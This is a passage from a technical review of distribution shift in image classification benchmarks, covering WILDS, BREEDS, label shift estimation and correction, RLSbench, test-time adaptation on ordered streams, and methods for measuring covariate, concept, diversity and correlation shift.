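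Koh and colleagues chose not to test shifts that introduce new classes. They removed test pictures of classes that don't occur in training, although a new camera may well record a new species.

The main score is macro F1. For one class, the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of pictures the classifier labels "ocelot" that show ocelots) and recall (the share of ocelot pictures it labels "ocelot"). Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all classes, so rare species count as much as common ones. In 2021 a standard network scored 47.0 on new pictures from the training cameras and 31.0 on pictures from the test cameras, while its accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%.

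F1 is sensitive to label shift. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the ocelots and mistakes 1% of all other pictures for ocelots. If ocelots appear in 10% of pictures, its F1 score for them is 0.85. If they appear in 1%, the score is 0.57, although both error rates are the same. Macro F1 also averages over different species in different test sets, and *Accuracy on the Line* points out that many species have ten or fewer test pictures. A drop of 16 points in macro F1 is therefore hard to attribute to backgrounds alone.

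### FMoW and PovertyMap: the view from above

FMoW's training images date from 2002 to 2013 and its test images from 2016 to 2018. All five regions occur in both periods. The main score is accuracy in the region where the model does worst, which is equivalent to testing only on that region. FMoW therefore combines domain generalization over time with subpopulation shift across regions.

| Region | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Drop in points |
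|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | 36.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | 10.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | 5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | 3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | 2.8 |

Koh and colleagues suggest that label shift explains part of the drop, since African images show single homes much more often than images from elsewhere, and recreational facilities much less often. They found no comparable change in class frequencies between the earlier and later periods. But the network classified older African images well, so a lasting difference between Africa and the other regions can't have caused its accuracy there to collapse. Either the mix of classes within Africa changed, or the buildings and land came to look different. A shortage of training images doesn't explain the collapse either, since Oceania also has few. Koh and colleagues also suggest that Africa may have changed more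 than other regions over these years, which fits the table better.

Some concept shift is also likely, because the classes describe what a place is used for. A plain rectangular roof could belong to a school or a clinic, and which is more likely may depend on the region and the year.

This problem is much larger in PovertyMap. Its label is an index of household assets from surveys, and the test countries don't appear in the training data. A satellite image shows roofs, roads and fields but not what people own. If metal roofs are a sign of wealth in one country and standard in another, the same image should get a different prediction in each, so $p(y|x)$ has changed, and recognizing roofs more accurately wouldn't correct this.

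The PovertyMap score is the lower of two correlations between predicted and measured wealth, one for urban areas and one for rural areas. A network trained with some data from the test countries scored 0.60, and one trained with none scored 0.45. Correlation does not detect the simplest form of concept shift. If every place in a country is poorer than it looks by the same amount, the predictions are all too high, but the correlation within that country stays the same.

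### Which in-distribution score to compare with

A drop in accuracy is usually measured against the model's score on new data from its training domains, but the test domains may be harder in themselves. In the wheat data, for instance, plants grow closer together in some countries, and crowded wheat heads are harder to tell apart wherever the training images come from.

Let $M_{A \to B}$ be the score of a model trained on $A$ and tested on $B$. The usual gap then has two parts:

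$$M_{train \to train} - M_{train \to test} = (M_{train \to train} - M_{test \to test}) + (M_{test \to test} - M_{train \to test})$$

The first part is a difference in difficulty, and only the second is an effect of the shift. Measuring $M_{test \to test}$ takes a large labelled training set from the test domains, which these data sets don't have. As a substitute, Koh and colleagues moved some data from the test domains, or from the later period in FMoW, into training and tested on the rest. We can use their scores from 2021 to estimate both parts:

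| Data set and score | Training domains | Test domains, after mixed training | Test domains, normal training | Difficulty | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2 | 82.9 | 71.0 | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 35.9 | 39.8 | 29.9 | −3.9 | 9.9 |
| FMoW, worst region | 58.3 | 48.6 | 32.3 | 9.7 | 16.3 |

For FMoW, the usual comparison overstates the effect of the shift by almost 10 points. For RxRx1, it understates the effect because the test batches contain less of the difficult cell type. The Camelyon17 figures are rough. Accuracy varied a lot between training runs, and the true effect of the shift is probably larger because only one slide from the test hospital went into training. The official Camelyon17 score, on all ten test slides, was 70.3%.

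The mixed training also provides some evidence against widespread concept shift. On FMoW's older images, average accuracy was 59.0% after training on both periods and 59.7% after training on the older one alone. If many places that look the same had needed different labels in the two periods, one network could hardly have done well on both, unless it could tell the period from the image.

### What the admission criteria filter out

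Koh and colleagues included a data set only if it met three criteria. The shift had to lower the performance of standard models substantially. The task, the score and the split had to resemble a real application, which rules out setups such as training a pedestrian detector only on daytime pictures and testing it at night. The training data had to contain something that could help a model handle the shift, usually several labelled domains from which it could learn what stays the same.

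The first criterion admits only shifts that lower performance. The team left out a data set that tested whether networks could recognize which kinds of object appear in driving scenes, because changes in weather, time of day and location made little difference. Shifts over time in online reviews also had only modest effects. Because WILDS was selected this way, its average drop in performance does not estimate the effect of a typical change of data source. The drop on Camelyon17 has the same limitation, since the team chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive.

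The third criterion tends to exclude sudden changes in what a label means, such as a new definition of a diagnosis, because earlier data may show no sign of them. Koh and colleagues also leave out feedback loops, in which the model affects its own future data.

One rejected data set shows why a performance gap between groups isn't enough to establish a shift. It records stops by New York police under the "stop-and-frisk" policy, and the task is to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Models did much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others. Koh and colleagues then trained separate models on the groups with the worst results, but the gaps did not shrink, meaning that $M_{test \to test}$ in the formula above was as low as $M_{train \to test}$.

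Underrepresentation couldn't explain the gaps either, since the worst results were for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues think the data are noisier for these groups, possibly because of biased policing. Black people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon were one-fifth as likely as White people to have one. Reweighting the groups would not make the records less noisy.

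### Scores since 2021

The first attempts to use the domain labels mostly failed. Koh and colleagues tried three methods, which either train a network to treat all domains alike or focus training on the domain with the highest error. On Camelyon17, the methods scored between 59.5% and 68.4%, while standard training scored 70.3%. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* added unlabelled data, also with limited success.

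Standard training still gives similar results on Camelyon17. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network reached 96.6% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals, 78.7% at the validation hospital and 67.3% at the test hospital. Neither the validation hospital nor the test hospital influenced training or model selection, so the 11-point difference between them suggests how much accuracy can vary from one new hospital to another.

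Methods that target appearance do much better. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes one that trains a classifier to give the same answer when a learned transformation changes how an image looks. It beat the best earlier baselines by more than 20 points on Camelyon17, but by only about one point on FMoW. We would expect this difference if the shift in Camelyon17 is mostly in the dye, while the shift in FMoW involves more than colour and texture. Koh and colleagues anticipated this and keep a separate leaderboard for methods that target staining or use outside training data.

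On FMoW, ordinary tuning has removed some of the early advantage of specialized methods. Irie and colleagues reduced the number of images per training step from 64 to 20, which raised worst-region accuracy from 31.4% to 34.4%. A higher learning rate and more frequent checks brought it to 34.8%, slightly above the 34.6% that a method designed for changes of domain had scored.

Many newer results come from networks pretrained on other images. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP did poorly on iWildCam and FMoW without further training and much better after fine-tuning. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) applied features from a model pretrained on other tissue images to Camelyon17, and explicitly separated its results from the standard leaderboard.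 Such scores are weaker evidence about the effect of changing hospitals, because the pretraining images may already cover a wide range of stains.

### Four components of subpopulation shift

WILDS sorts shifts by whether the test domains are new. Yang and colleagues ask instead how attributes and classes are distributed. Their formula, which we applied to the distant cow, multiplies a factor for the core features, a factor for the attributes, $p(a|y,x_{core})/p(a|x_{core})$, and the class frequency $p(y)$. They assume that the first factor stays the same and define four components from the other two:

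| Component | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | $p(a \mid y, x_{core})$ is much larger than $p(a \mid x_{core})$ | The two are equal |
| Attribute imbalance | $p(a \mid y, x_{core})$ is much larger than $p(a' \mid y, x_{core})$ | The two are equal |
| Class imbalance | $p(y)$ is much larger than $p(y')$ | The two are equal |
| Attribute generalization | $p(a \mid y, x_{core}) = 0$ for some values of $a$ | These values occur |

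If the training photos show cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, there is a spurious correlation between animal and background. If 90% of the photos of both animals were taken by day, the data has an attribute imbalance. If no training photo shows snow, recognizing a cow on snow requires attribute generalization.

Yang and colleagues argue that attribute imbalance lowers a model's confidence for rare attributes through the middle factor, but this doesn't follow from their definition. In the daylight example, the factor is 0.9/0.9 = 1 by day and 0.1/0.1 = 1 at night, so the label probability is the same at both times. The imbalance is then pure covariate shift, and it does harm because the network has few night pictures to learn from.

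A single data set can have several components. FMoW requires attribute generalization to new years, has few images from Africa, and contains a correlation between region and land use. The scheme does not cover a change in what counts as a tumour, because that would alter the first factor. Yang and colleagues tested 20 training methods on 12 data sets and found that the methods helped with some components but not others.

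### BREEDS: new kinds of the same animal

Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, created a distribution shift from ImageNet without collecting new pictures. They grouped its classes into broader ones, such as "dog", and randomly split the members of each group between training and testing. A network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognize Dalmatians. They started from WordNet, the dictionary-like hierarchy behind ImageNet's classes, but had to rearrange it because WordNet groups words by meaning, putting umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", for example.

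One of the four resulting tasks, Living-17, has 17 broad classes of living things with four ImageNet classes in each, two for training and two for testing. Every broad class has the same number of ImageNet classes, so there is no label shift. The labeling rule also stays the same, since Dalmatians and poodles are both dogs, so the change is covariate shift for any recognizable picture. All the pictures come from the same collection, which avoids accidental differences like those between ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

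Most networks lost more than 30% of their accuracy on the new members. People lost little accuracy when they sorted pictures into two unnamed groups after seeing examples, and their loss was within the margin of error on two of the four tasks. Retraining a network's last layer on the new members helped, but accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on them from the start.

This doesn't fit the strict definition of subpopulation shift, although Santurkar and colleagues call it that. If each original class is a domain, the four members of a broad class have weights of ½, ½, 0 and 0 in training and 0, 0, ½ and ½ in testing. No test domain occurs in training, so this is domain generalization, and reweighting the training pictures can't help, as with the embroidered cows.

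Yang and colleagues classify Living-17 as attribute generalization, with the breed or species as the unseen attribute. This category fits less well than it does when the attribute is the background. Different classes can share a background, such as cows and camels on snow, but the breed or species determines the class, since only a dog can be a Dalmatian. The breed or species is also part of the animal's appearance, so it is hard to separate from the core features.

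The same training method can have different effects on two shifts that both involve unseen attributes. Training on repainted photographs reduced errors on ImageNet-R, where the style is new. But when Santurkar and colleagues used repainted photographs for BREEDS and then retrained the last layer, the networks did consistently worse than others, perhaps because texture helps to identify an unfamiliar breed.

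BREEDS could also produce subpopulation shift in the strict sense. Santurkar and colleagues mention a milder version in which training and testing contain the same subpopulations in different proportions, for example mostly poodles in one and mostly Dalmatians in the other.

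## Label shift, new classes and ordered streams

The broad classes in BREEDS are equally common in training and testing, and most image test sets, including ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, are similarly balanced. This is convenient because every class has the same weight in the average accuracy, but it also fixes $p(y)$ and so removes label shift. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) notes that most benchmarks for adapting models to new data have little or no change in class frequencies. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) points out that classes are rarely equally common in real tasks.

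Accuracy on a balanced set can therefore mislead. Suppose a program flags 90% of tumour patches and 10% of normal ones. On a balanced set, nine in ten flagged patches show tumour. If only 5% of patches in use show tumour, the program flags 4.5% of all patches correctly and 9.5% wrongly, so only about a third of flagged patches show tumour. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases. A program that never flags a patch scores 50% on the balanced set but 95% in use, which is higher than the first program's accuracy.

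### Correcting for new class frequencies

A classifier's probabilities depend on how common each class was in training. If the new frequencies are known and the shift is pure label shift, a user can correct the probabilities without retraining. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution. Since $q(x|y) = p(x|y)$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$q(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,q(y)}{q(x)} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \cdot \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y|x)$$

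The factor $p(x)/q(x)$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when we make the probabilities add up to 1:

$$q(y|x) = \frac{\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y|x)}{\sum_{y'} \frac{q(y')}{p(y')}\,p(y'|x)}$$

In words, multiply each predicted probability by the ratio of the new class frequency to the old one, then renormalize.

If a classifier trained on half positives and half negatives is used where 5% of pictures are positive, its predicted probabilities can be corrected using the ratio of each class's new frequency to its training frequency. The ratios are 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for positives and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for negatives. For a picture with a predicted probability of 0.80 of being positive, the weighted values are 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08 for positive and 0.20 × 1.9 = 0.38 for negative. The corrected probability of positive is 0.08/0.46, or about 0.17, so the most likely label changes to negative. Positive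 remains the more likely label only if the original probability was above 0.95.

### Estimating the frequencies without labels

Usually nobody knows the new class frequencies, but there are two common ways to estimate them from unlabelled pictures. The first uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer $\hat y$ for each true class $y$. Lipton and colleagues call their version black box shift estimation because it needs only the classifier's answers. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in the 1960s.

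If pictures within a class look the same as before, the classifier also confuses classes as often as before, so $q(\hat y|y) = p(\hat y|y)$. The overall share of each answer is then

$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y|y)\,q(y)$$

The left side comes from counting the model's predictions on the new pictures, and $p(\hat y|y)$ comes from labelled pictures held out from training. That leaves as many equations as unknowns, one for each class. The tumour program flags 90% of patches with a tumour and 10% of patches without one. It flags 14% of the new patches, so the tumour share $s$ satisfies $0.14 = 0.9s + 0.1(1-s)$, which gives $s = 0.05$.

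The equations have a unique solution only if the confusion matrix is invertible. If a classifier can't tell bath towels from dishrags at all, its answers may reveal how many pictures show one or the other but not how many show each. Near this point the estimate becomes very sensitive to chance. An error of one percentage point in the share of flagged patches changes the tumour estimate by 1.25 points. With a weak program that flags 55% of tumours and 45% of normal patches, the same error changes it by 10 points. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound that holds with high probability and shows the same dependence:

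$$\|\hat w - w\|^2 \le \frac{C}{\sigma_{min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{k \log m}{m}\right)$$

Here $w$ is the list of ratios $q(y)/p(y)$, $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled pictures, $k$ is the number of classes and $C$ is a constant. The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, $\sigma_{min}$, is zero when the matrix can't be inverted. Merging the classes that the classifier confuses, or using its probabilities instead of its predicted labels, can help.

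The second method comes from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, and it applies a general statistical technique called expectation-maximization (EM):

1. Start with the training frequencies as the estimate.
2. Correct every prediction on the new pictures with the formula above, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate.
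4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the tumour program gives flagged patches a tumour probability of 0.9 and all others 0.1, which is correct for balanced data. The estimated tumour share starts at 50%, drops to 21%, then 12%, then 9%, and eventually settles at 5%.

Saerens and colleagues tried both methods on three medical data sets of numerical measurements rather than images. They trained networks on equal numbers of cases from each class and tested them on data in which 20% of cases were positive.

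| Data | Estimated share, confusion matrix | Estimated share, EM | Accuracy before correction | After correction with EM | After correction with the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 31.3% | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 26.2% | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 21.5% | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

Correcting when nothing has changed can slightly reduce accuracy, so both teams suggest testing for a shift first. In an experiment on artificial data, the test that Saerens and colleagues used detected every change in class frequencies and gave no false alarms in ten runs where the frequencies stayed the same.

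### When the estimates go wrong

EM relies on the classifier's probabilities, so these need to be calibrated, meaning that nine in ten pictures given a probability of 0.9 should be positive. Suppose the tumour program is overconfident and outputs 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. EM then settles at 13% instead of 5%, while the confusion matrix still gives 5%, because the program's answers haven't changed. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove that EM converges to the right frequencies, given enough data, if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. They also show that in a two-class example like this one, the error grows in proportion to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift.

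Neural networks are often miscalibrated, but held-out labelled pictures can be used to improve their calibration. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, divided a network's raw scores by one fitted number and added a fitted constant for each class. They then drew new class frequencies at random and resampled the test pictures to match. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the strongest shift and 10,000 test pictures, calibration reduced EM's median squared error in the ratios from 1.72 to 0.12. This made EM more accurate than a confusion matrix method, whose error fell from 0.44 to 0.30. One reason is that a confusion matrix based only on the network's answers ignores how confident the network was in each one.

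The correction also improved accuracy, though the shift doesn't explain all of the gain. On CIFAR-10, calibrated EM added about 6 percentage points under the strongest shift and less than 1 under the mildest. On CIFAR-100, it added 24 and 21 points. The CIFAR-100 gain hardly depended on the size of the shift, so it probably came mostly from correcting a bias that the network already had. In a test on photographs of the retina, where the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%, EM raised accuracy by 2.2 points without calibration and by 4.6 with it.

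Calibration doesn't help if the pictures within a class also change. Suppose a new hospital uses a darker dye, and the tumour program now flags 20% of normal patches instead of 10%, while its error rate on tumour patches stays the same. If 5% of patches show tumour, the program flags 23.5% of all patches, and the confusion matrix from the old hospital turns this into an estimate that 17% show tumour. The program's answers on unlabelled patches are equally consistent with more tumours and with more false alarms on normal tissue. More generally, Tasche notes that when label shift and covariate shift occur together, unlabelled test data don't determine the shift without further assumptions.

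### RLSbench: new frequencies and new appearances

RLSbench tests how well methods work when class frequencies and the inputs within each class both change. Garg and colleagues formed 56 pairs of a training source and a test source from 14 data sets of images, text and tables. The image pairs include BREEDS, ImageNetV2 pictures sorted into the BREEDS classes, and Camelyon17 and FMoW from WILDS. In most of these pairs, the test pictures look different from the training pictures, but class frequencies differ little. The team therefore drew new test frequencies at random, at four levels of severity, and resampled the test pictures to match. With the original frequencies as a fifth level and two draws at each level, this gave 560 pairs.

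The researchers trained more than 30,000 models using 13 methods that adapt a classifier with unlabelled test data. Most methods helped when class frequencies changed little. At the most severe level of change, all the popular methods except Noisy Student did worse on the image data than a classifier with no adaptation.

Label shift is a problem for methods that train a network until its features have the same distribution in the training and test pictures. If half the training patches but only 5% of the test patches show tumour, a perfect match would give tumour features to 45% of the test patches, even though those patches are normal.

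Garg and colleagues added two corrections to the existing methods. During training, they resampled the test pictures so that the classifier's predicted labels were equally common. Afterwards, they estimated the new class frequencies and applied the reweighting formula. Together, the corrections often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy under large shifts and changed it by less than 0.5 points when class frequencies stayed the same. Re-estimating batch normalization averages had worked well on ImageNet-C but lost much of its accuracy under severe label shift. With both corrections, it was among the best methods. Methods designed for this combined problem usually did worse than older methods with the two corrections.

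These results suggest that approximate class frequencies help even when the label shift assumption is false, although accuracy stayed below what the true frequencies would have allowed. The resampling in RLSbench changes the number of pictures in each class but not the kinds of picture, whereas in practice both can change together. Garg and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 epidemic, in which the share of positive cases changed along with treatment, the age of patients and the virus itself.

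### Classes that were absent from training

The reweighting formula fails for a class that never occurs in training because it would divide by zero, as with the embroidered cows. Lipton and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. A classifier trained on cows and camels has no output for "goat", so it divides all the probability between cow and camel. If 10% of the test pictures show goats and the classifier labels them all as cows, an estimate based on a confusion matrix from cows and camels counts them as extra cows.

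Such pictures call for a detector of unknown inputs. A simple detector rejects a picture if the highest class probability is below a threshold. But a network can give a known class a high probability when the picture shows a goat. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that the probabilities of complex models don't fully represent uncertainty and so can't guarantee that a monitor will predict failures. Another approach assumes that the known classes look the same as before, so any test pictures that no mixture of those classes could produce must belong to a new class. A brown cow in an unfamiliar pose breaks this assumption, and the method may wrongly label it as a new animal.

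Like the tumour program, these detectors produce a larger share of false alarms when what they look for is rare. Suppose 1% of pictures show new classes, and a detector rejects 90% of those and 5% of the others. Only about 15% of the pictures it rejects will show new classes.

In their standard form, none of the five benchmarks tests whether a model can detect images from unknown classes. ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2 contain only ImageNet classes, and WILDS removes new species from iWildCam's test pictures. ObjectNet has 200 classes that ImageNet lacks, which could serve as unknown classes, but the usual test leaves them out. A separate set, ImageNet-O, does test detection, using pictures from outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes.

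### When classes arrive in runs

A deployed classifier often receives pictures in a stream where similar ones follow each other, such as the frames of a video or a burst from a camera trap. Even if the class frequencies over a year match those in training, a single batch may contain only one or two classes. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a stream by two separate properties, the shift in its distribution and the correlation between neighbouring pictures.

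A fixed classifier gives each picture the same answer regardless of the order in which the pictures arrive. Order matters only for methods that use information from other pictures. Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model during use without labels, often does this. For example, batch normalization can subtract a feature map's average over the current batch. If every picture in the batch shows a zebra, a feature map that responds to stripes has a high average, and subtracting it removes the evidence for "zebra".

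Methods that train a model on its own predictions can also fail when most of the images come from a few classes. The model may learn to predict those classes more often, then train on those predictions and become more skewed towards them. Eventually it may give almost every picture one of a few labels.

Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) produced such failures with ImageNet-C in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*. Their stream went through the 15 corruptions one after another at the highest severity. Within each corruption, 50 classes had 100 pictures each and the other 950 had one each, so 5% of the classes supplied 84% of the pictures. The common classes changed with each corruption. The adapting model learned from the predictions of a "teacher", a slowly updated average of its own weights.

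Their remedy keeps the 1,024 most recent predictions and rescales them so every class gets about the same total probability. The model then learns partly from these balanced predictions. A second version uses the true class frequencies, which a real user wouldn't know.

| Speed of adaptation | Error without balancing | Balanced to equal frequencies | Balanced to true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
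| High | 86.8% | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| Medium | 48.3% | 42.9% | 42.5% |
| Low | 47.5% | 49.1% | 48.2% |

At high speed, two of the three runs without balancing collapsed. Assuming equal class frequencies worked nearly as well as using the true ones, even though the classes in this stream are far from equally frequent, so most of the benefit seems to come from preventing collapse. At low speed, where the model was already stable, balancing made it slightly worse. Amar and Lindenbaum also found that the drift towards fewer classes was slower but still present when the stream was balanced, so uneven frequencies worsen the problem but don't create it.

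Researchers can impose an order on almost any labelled test set. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that covers more than 20 adaptation methods and can add correlation between neighbouring pictures to ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C and other sets. They conclude that no type of method is best for every shift. Even in their main comparison of natural and synthetic shifts, one method that updates its class frequencies during testing raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 60.9% to 63.1% but reduced it on corrupted pictures from 25.5% to 3.9%. For video, *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) compares random batches, streams sorted by class and batches of a single class, and its own method does almost equally well on all three.

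The order of the pictures can also help a classifier. Suppose 10% of a camera's pictures show deer, but 80% of the pictures that come right after a deer picture do. If the classifier gives one of these next pictures a probability of 0.40 for "deer", using 0.8 instead of 0.1 in the reweighting formula raises it to 0.96. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) develops this idea and reports gains on camera-trap and other data. Its method includes an optional check that moves predictions back towards the original ones when the order is uninformative. The bursts in iWildCam have this kind of structure, but its official score does not depend on the order of the pictures.

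## Measuring which shifts a benchmark contains

The way a benchmark's creators collected its pictures suggests which kinds of shift it contains, but not how large each one is. Several teams have tried to measure the shifts from the data. To tell covariate shift from concept shift, they all have to compare $p(y|x)$ in the training data with $p(y|x)$ in the test data, but the training data provides no value for pictures outside its support. For example, ImageNet's photographs don't show what label its annotators would have given an embroidered cow.

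*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, by Hongbo Chen and Li Charlie Xia, shows how this undermines earlier theory. The training distribution fixes $p(y|x)$ only for pictures that can occur in training, and for all others any value is consistent with the definition. Earlier error bounds nevertheless measured concept shift as an average difference between the two label probabilities, for example over the test pictures:

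$$E_{x \sim test}\Big[\,\big|p_{train}(y|x) - p_{test}(y|x)\big|\,\Big]$$

Suppose 20% of the test pictures are ordinary photographs of cows, labelled as they were in training, and the other 80% show embroidered cows, all labelled "cow". The photographs add nothing to the average. For each embroidered cow, the test probability of "cow" is 1 and the training probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the average could be anything from 0 to 0.8, however many training photographs there are.

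In practice the problem is worse, because two collections of photographs almost never contain exactly the same picture, even when they come from the same source. Anyone comparing their labels must first decide which pictures count as alike, and this decision can change the answer.

### Pairing nearby pictures

Chen and Xia pair training pictures with nearby test pictures and compare the labels within each pair. They find the pairs with optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Moving probability from one point to another costs the amount moved times the distance. A plan $\gamma$ states how much of the probability of each training picture $x_s$ goes to each test picture $x_t$, and the cost of the best plan measures the covariate shift:

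$$S_{cov} = \min_{\gamma}\Big\{E_{\gamma}\big[d(x_s,x_t)\big] + \beta H(\gamma)\Big\}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two pictures, and $H(\gamma)$ measures how far the plan departs from random pairing. Giving $H$ a small positive weight $\beta$ ensures that there is only one best plan, $\gamma^*$. Concept shift is then the average difference between label distributions within the pairs:

$$S_{con} = E_{(x_s,x_t)\sim\gamma^*}\Big[W_1\big(p_{train}(y|x_s),\,p_{test}(y|x_t)\big)\Big]$$

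$W_1$ is again a transport distance, this time between label distributions. Each pair matches a picture from the training data with one from the test data, so both label distributions are defined even if the two sets share no pictures.

Together the two measures limit the error on the test data:

$$\epsilon_{test} \le \epsilon_{train} + L_h L'_\ell\, S_{cov} + L_\ell\, S_{con}$$

The test error is at most the error on the training distribution plus a multiple of the covariate shift and a multiple of the concept shift. The constant $L_h$ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the input. $L'_\ell$ and $L_\ell$ limit how fast the measured error can change with the output and the true label, respectively. A classifier whose output changes more slowly therefore has a smaller covariate term but the same concept term.

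The estimation procedure, DataShifts, works as follows:

1. Choose a space in which to measure distances, such as the features in a network's last hidden layer.
2. Split the training sample into random halves $S_1$ and $S_2$ and the test sample into $T_1$ and $T_2$. With $W$ for the transport cost between two samples, estimate the covariate shift from

$$\hat S_{cov}^2 = \Big|\tfrac12 W(S_1,T_1)^2 + \tfrac12 W(S_2,T_2)^2 - \tfrac12 W(S_1,S_2)^2 - \tfrac12 W(T_1,T_2)^2\Big|$$

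3. Pair the full samples and average the distance between labels over the pairs.
4. Insert both estimates into the bound.

Even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart in a space with many dimensions, and the subtraction in step 2 corrects for this.

Chen and Xia tried this on two image data sets. ColoredMNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits in two classes, coloured so that each colour goes mostly with one class in training and mostly with the other in the test data. PACS contains 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each test uses a style that was absent from training. They trained networks in the standard way and with two methods that make features from different domains more alike, and computed the bound at 50 points during each training run. On ColoredMNIST, the bound followed the test error closely, and those two methods lowered both. On PACS, the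 bound was much looser but still followed the same trend as the test error. It may therefore help to compare networks on PACS, but it is of little use for predicting how many mistakes a network will make.

ColoredMNIST contains real concept shift, because the probability of a label changes between training and test even given the whole picture. *Invariant Risk Minimization* introduced the dataset with a quarter of the digits deliberately mislabelled, so shape alone doesn't determine the label and colour adds information. If colour matches the label in 85% of training pictures and 10% of test pictures, then when a digit's shape and colour both indicate the same class, Bayes' theorem gives that class a probability of 0.94 in training and 0.25 in the test data.

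The method can also give a nonzero estimate of concept shift when no label has changed. Turning the cows and camels training data into four equal groups requires moving 20% of the probability away from cows on grass and another 20% away from camels on sand. If the network's features place the two backgrounds closer together than the two animals, the optimal plan pairs cows on grass with cows on sand. The labels then agree in every pair, so the estimated concept shift is zero. But if the features place the backgrounds farther apart than the animals, the optimal plan pairs cows on grass with camels on grass, and the labels differ in 40% of pairs. A large estimate can therefore mean that the labels changed or that the network learned unsuitable features.

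Ambiguous pictures also inflate the estimate. Suppose half the pictures of blurry fish in both sets are labeled "striped". Two paired labels will differ half the time even though there is no shift. Chen and Xia proved a limit on this bias and measured it in simulated data where the true concept shift was 1. The estimate was 1.14 when the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and 11.3 when it had a standard deviation of 10.

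### New features and changed correlations

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, set label changes aside. They assume that a single labelling rule holds in both sets and depends only on core features, such as an animal's shape. For the remaining features $z$, such as the background, they define two quantities, with $p$ for training and $q$ for test:

$$D_{div} = \frac12\int_{\mathcal S}\big|p(z)-q(z)\big|\,dz$$

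$$D_{cor} = \frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y\big|p(y|z)-q(y|z)\big|\,dz$$

Diversity shift covers the features $\mathcal S$ that occur in only one of the two sets. Correlation shift covers the features $\mathcal T$ that occur in both sets but have a different relation to the class in each. The square root in the definition of correlation shift gives little weight to features that are rare in either set. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

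For the cows and camels, diversity shift is 0 because grass and sand occur in both sets. On both grass and sand, the two class probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5. The two changes of 0.4 add up to 0.8, so correlation shift is ½ × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.4. If every test picture showed snow, diversity shift would be 1 and correlation shift would be 0.

With real pictures nobody has a list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues let a network find them:

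1. Draw equally many training and test pictures, with every class equally common in both.
2. Train a network to guess which set a picture comes from. It reduces the picture to eight numbers and bases its guess on these and the label. The eight numbers serve as $z$.
3. Estimate how densely each set, and each class within it, fills the space of these numbers, by placing a small bell curve on every picture's position and adding the curves up.
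4. Evaluate both formulas at 10,000 random points. A point counts towards diversity shift if either density is practically zero (below $10^{-12}$), and towards correlation shift if both exceed 0.0005.

Averages over five runs, with standard errors, came out as follows:

| Data | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Data without a shift | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
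| Camelyon17 | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| ColoredMNIST | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.06 ± 0.05 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
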